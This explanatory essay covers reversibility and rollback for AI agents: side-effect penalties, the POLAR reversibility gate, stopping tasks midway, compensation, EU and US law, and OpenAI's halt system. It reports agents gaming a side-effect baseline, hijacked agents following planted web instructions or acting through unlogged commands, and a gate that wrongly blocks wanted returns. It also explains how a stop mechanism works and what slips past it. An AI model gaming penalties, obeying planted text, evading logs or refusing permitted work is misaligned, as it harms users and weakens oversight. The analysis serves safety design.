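A selective gate has to know which effects are irreversible. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Later researchers replaced this yes-or-no test with degrees. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues measured how much harder an agent's actions make it to reach other states of the world:

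*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the state after the agent has acted, *b* is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing, and *R*(*s*, *x*) measures from 0 to 1 how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. Suppose a file can be present, archived or deleted, and an agent can move it freely in and out of the archive. With "present" as the baseline, archiving scores 0, while deleting scores 2/3 because two of the three states can no longer be reached.

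An agent's penalty for side effects depends on the baseline used to measure them. If an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the baseline is a world in which the vase breaks, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the incentive to break the vase, but it also removes any credit for cancelling a mistaken hotel booking, because the booking is by then part of the baseline.

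Attainable utility preservation (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, 2020) bases its penalty on goals instead of states. The penalty for action *a* is based on Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|, where *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could pursue some other goal *i* afterwards and ∅ means doing nothing. Spending the whole travel budget would incur a large penalty because it prevents other trips.

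Researchers tested both measures mainly in small simulated worlds, where they could compute what an agent was able to reach. An email agent has no comparable model of its recipients. If its model covers only the sender's mailbox, deleting the copy in the sent folder appears to restore the original state exactly.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, avoid the computation by having a person describe each tool in advance. Before a call that would change something, their gate looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and scores each step:

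| What the description gives for the tool | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | *w* |
| An inverse that works only under a condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A compensation that leaves a loss | *w*(1 − loss) |
| The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| The tool has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is the describer's confidence in the entry. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. With an invented weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, a hotel booking scores 0.855 and goes ahead. Adding a confirmation email to the plan lowers its score to 0, so the gate blocks it. Ten hotel bookings also score 0.855, although they could incur ten fees, so the score doesn't measure total loss.

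Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of six models and three companies. The best results came from weaker models on the airline tasks, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. On the shop tasks, the score of the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges there that the customers may have wanted.

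Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested the gate when it was restricted to exact inverses. The airline's description contained none, so the gate refused nearly every change, yet the gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The task score also doesn't measure harm prevented, as they acknowledge. The study is better evidence that people can write such descriptions and inspect the resulting decisions than that refusing low-scoring actions makes agents safer.

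Asking the customer to confirm a return would be better than refusing it. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks, but withheld its comparative results because their records conflicted. This version looks for a word of agreement in the user's recent messages, so it could count a "yes" to another question as consent. A record like the one for the renewal would prevent that.

### Stopping after step two of four

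Users may still need to stop an approved task while it is running. Suppose an agent has to book a refundable flight, book a hotel that charges 50 dollars for cancellation, hire a car and email the traveller, in that order. The flight and hotel bookings succeed. The runtime sends the car request at 60 seconds, and the user presses "stop" at 62 seconds, before any reply arrives.

| Response | What the runtime sends after the stop | What the traveller has |
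|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | Nothing | A flight, a hotel and possibly a car, with cancellation deadlines approaching |
| Finish to a consistent point | A query about the car, or the same request under the same key | A flight and a hotel, with the car settled one way or the other |
| Compensate | Cancellations for the car, hotel and flight | No trip, and a 50-dollar fee |

None of the options can recall the car request. Halting at once is the only one that sends nothing new, so it is the safest if someone may have hijacked the agent. The runtime should still record any late reply from the car company.

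Finishing to a consistent point suits a user who wants to change the later steps. Because the user has just said stop, querying the status of the car request is better than resending it, which would hire the car under the same key if the first request had never arrived. Compensation suits a user who no longer wants the trip, but it requires several new requests, each of which can time out.

If the user doesn't explain and then goes offline, waiting can cost money. Suppose the hotel's cancellation fee rises from 50 to 300 dollars at six o'clock, and rebooking the room later would cost 80 dollars extra. Let *q* be the chance that the user still wants the trip. Counting only the hotel, cancelling now costs 50 + 80*q* dollars on average, and leaving the booking alone costs 300(1 − *q*). Cancelling is cheaper if *q* is below about 66%. A runtime could ask at the start, while the user is still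 available, whether to cancel or keep the booking in this situation.

This comparison is based on an invented case, but the point is general. A stop order can take effect immediately for requests the runtime hasn't sent, but requests already sent require a second decision about what to do with any effects they have had.

### Who carries out the compensation

If the user pressed "stop" because the agent was following instructions planted in a web page, that agent shouldn't be the one to undo its actions, because a refund tool can send money to the wrong person as easily as a payment tool can. STRATUS gives undo to a separate agent, but a second model that reads the same conversation could follow the same planted instructions.

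A small recovery program is safer. It needs a log that the agent can't edit, containing each request, its key and the compensating action that the runtime stored before sending the request. It also needs its own credential, limited to cancelling the bookings in the log and refunding the original card. If only the agent's credential can cancel the hotel booking, the company can't cancel it after revoking that credential.

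The log may also be incomplete, because a hijacked agent could have acted through a shell command that no adapter recorded. Somebody should compare the log with the records of the services the agent could reach. A person should also handle compensations that require judgement, such as writing to a client to correct a false message.

### A safe halt in law and in company policy

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse the output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which corresponds to the habituation problem.

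These duties don't apply yet. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the European Commission. The law firm Cobalt gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for certain systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants and emails the rejections would probably be high-risk, while a travel-booking agent normally would not.

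For that agent, the employer can reverse a rejection in its own records, but the applicant will still have read the email, and no wording of the law could change that. A maker could meet the purpose of the rule by having a person review rejections before they are sent. Article 14 requires something similar for one use, remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

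The article doesn't define a safe state. For a machine, it may mean that the motor has stopped. For the trip above, it isn't obviously safe to halt the process while it's unknown whether the car was booked and the hotel fee is rising. A useful standard would require a list of open requests, existing effects and approaching deadlines.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The research safeguards include a system that can stop a running job. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that this system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the system refuses the stopped job's next request for model output, and that the delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions. If the system itself fails, it refuses all such requests.

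The 35 seconds therefore limit how long a model can go on choosing actions, but those actions can take effect later. An agent that made a tool call every five seconds could send seven more calls in that time, and any of them might commit after the model has stopped. This matters less in OpenAI's research, where models run in sandboxes and should have few unfinished requests to outside companies. A company that copied the mechanism for an agent with a payment tool would also need to block the tool's outgoing requests and then deal with those already sent.

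### Rollback promises that someone can check

A testable undo promise specifies which effects it covers, how long the user has to ask, what the runtime will do and by when, what will remain afterwards, and the assumptions behind it. No one can test "You can undo anything the agent does" because it leaves out most of these details. The terms below are invented but realistic.

| Effect | Ask by | The runtime will | Residue | Assumptions |
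|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file | 30 days after the edit | Restore the old contents within a minute | An entry in the version history; any copies people made | The runtime saved the old version, and nobody has edited the file since |
| Hotel booking | 5:30 p.m. on the day before arrival | Get a cancellation number by 6:00 p.m. | A 50-dollar fee; the room may not be available again | The hotel honours its terms and accepts repeated cancellations |
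| Card charge | 60 days after the charge | Issue a refund within a day; the money arrives within ten working days | Both entries on the statement; any fees caused by the gap | The card account is open and the refund has its own idempotency key |
| Email | Before the runtime releases it, 10 minutes after the agent writes it | Delete the draft | None | The agent has no other way to send email |

The hotel's own deadline is 6:00 p.m., and the half-hour margin leaves time to retry a cancellation that gets no reply. The email has no entry for the period after release because the runtime can't promise anything once the email is released. The runtime can offer to send a correction, but it should label this as a correction rather than an undo.

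A company could test the file promise by making an edit, requesting the rollback at the last permitted moment, and comparing the folder with a copy made before the edit. Any difference not listed in the residue column is a failure. If 300 such tests produced no failure, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Cordon's 15 successful restorations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%. For the hotel promise, the company would learn more from a few tests with real bookings than from many with a simulated hotel, because the main assumption is about how the hotel behaves.

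For a task with several effects, the agent should promise rollback only until the earliest of their deadlines and disclose everything that would remain after each effect is reversed. If the agent books the hotel and charges the card, the user can reverse the whole task only until 5:30 p.m. on the day before arrival, even though the charge alone would be refundable for longer. Once the confirmation email has gone out, the promise has to exclude it.

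Because a cancellation or refund can itself time out, the promise must also allow the runtime to report a rollback as unresolved.

### Reversal by law

Sometimes the law lets people undo an effect that a tool can't reverse. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets people avoid the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from what they received.

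The section dates from 1999 and suits the case of a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's website. It applies less clearly when the person's own agent makes the mistake, because the rule covers an error "made by the individual". A shop can also avoid the rule by showing a confirmation page, even if an agent clicks through it without anyone reading it. Under another part of section 10, if two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can sometimes avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Agreeing to use idempotency keys might count as such a procedure, but a court would have to decide.

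In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so cancelling the room in the trip above would depend on the hotel's own terms.

Customers have a more practical way to recover card payments. Under the US rules for credit cards, a customer has 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to dispute it in writing. The card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days. It may then take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. A duplicate renewal is a fairly clear billing error. It would be harder to claim that the charge was unauthorized, because the customer gave the agent the card.

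These rules determine who bears the loss. They don't restore the earlier state, and they work too slowly to help with a hotel deadline the same night. They can also cause a duplicate payment. If the runtime refunds 1,200 dollars while the customer's bank is taking back the same 1,200 through a chargeback, the customer receives 2,400. The refund and the chargeback go through different systems and share no idempotency key, so the merchant's runtime should treat an open dispute as a compensation in progress and hold the refund until the bank has decided.
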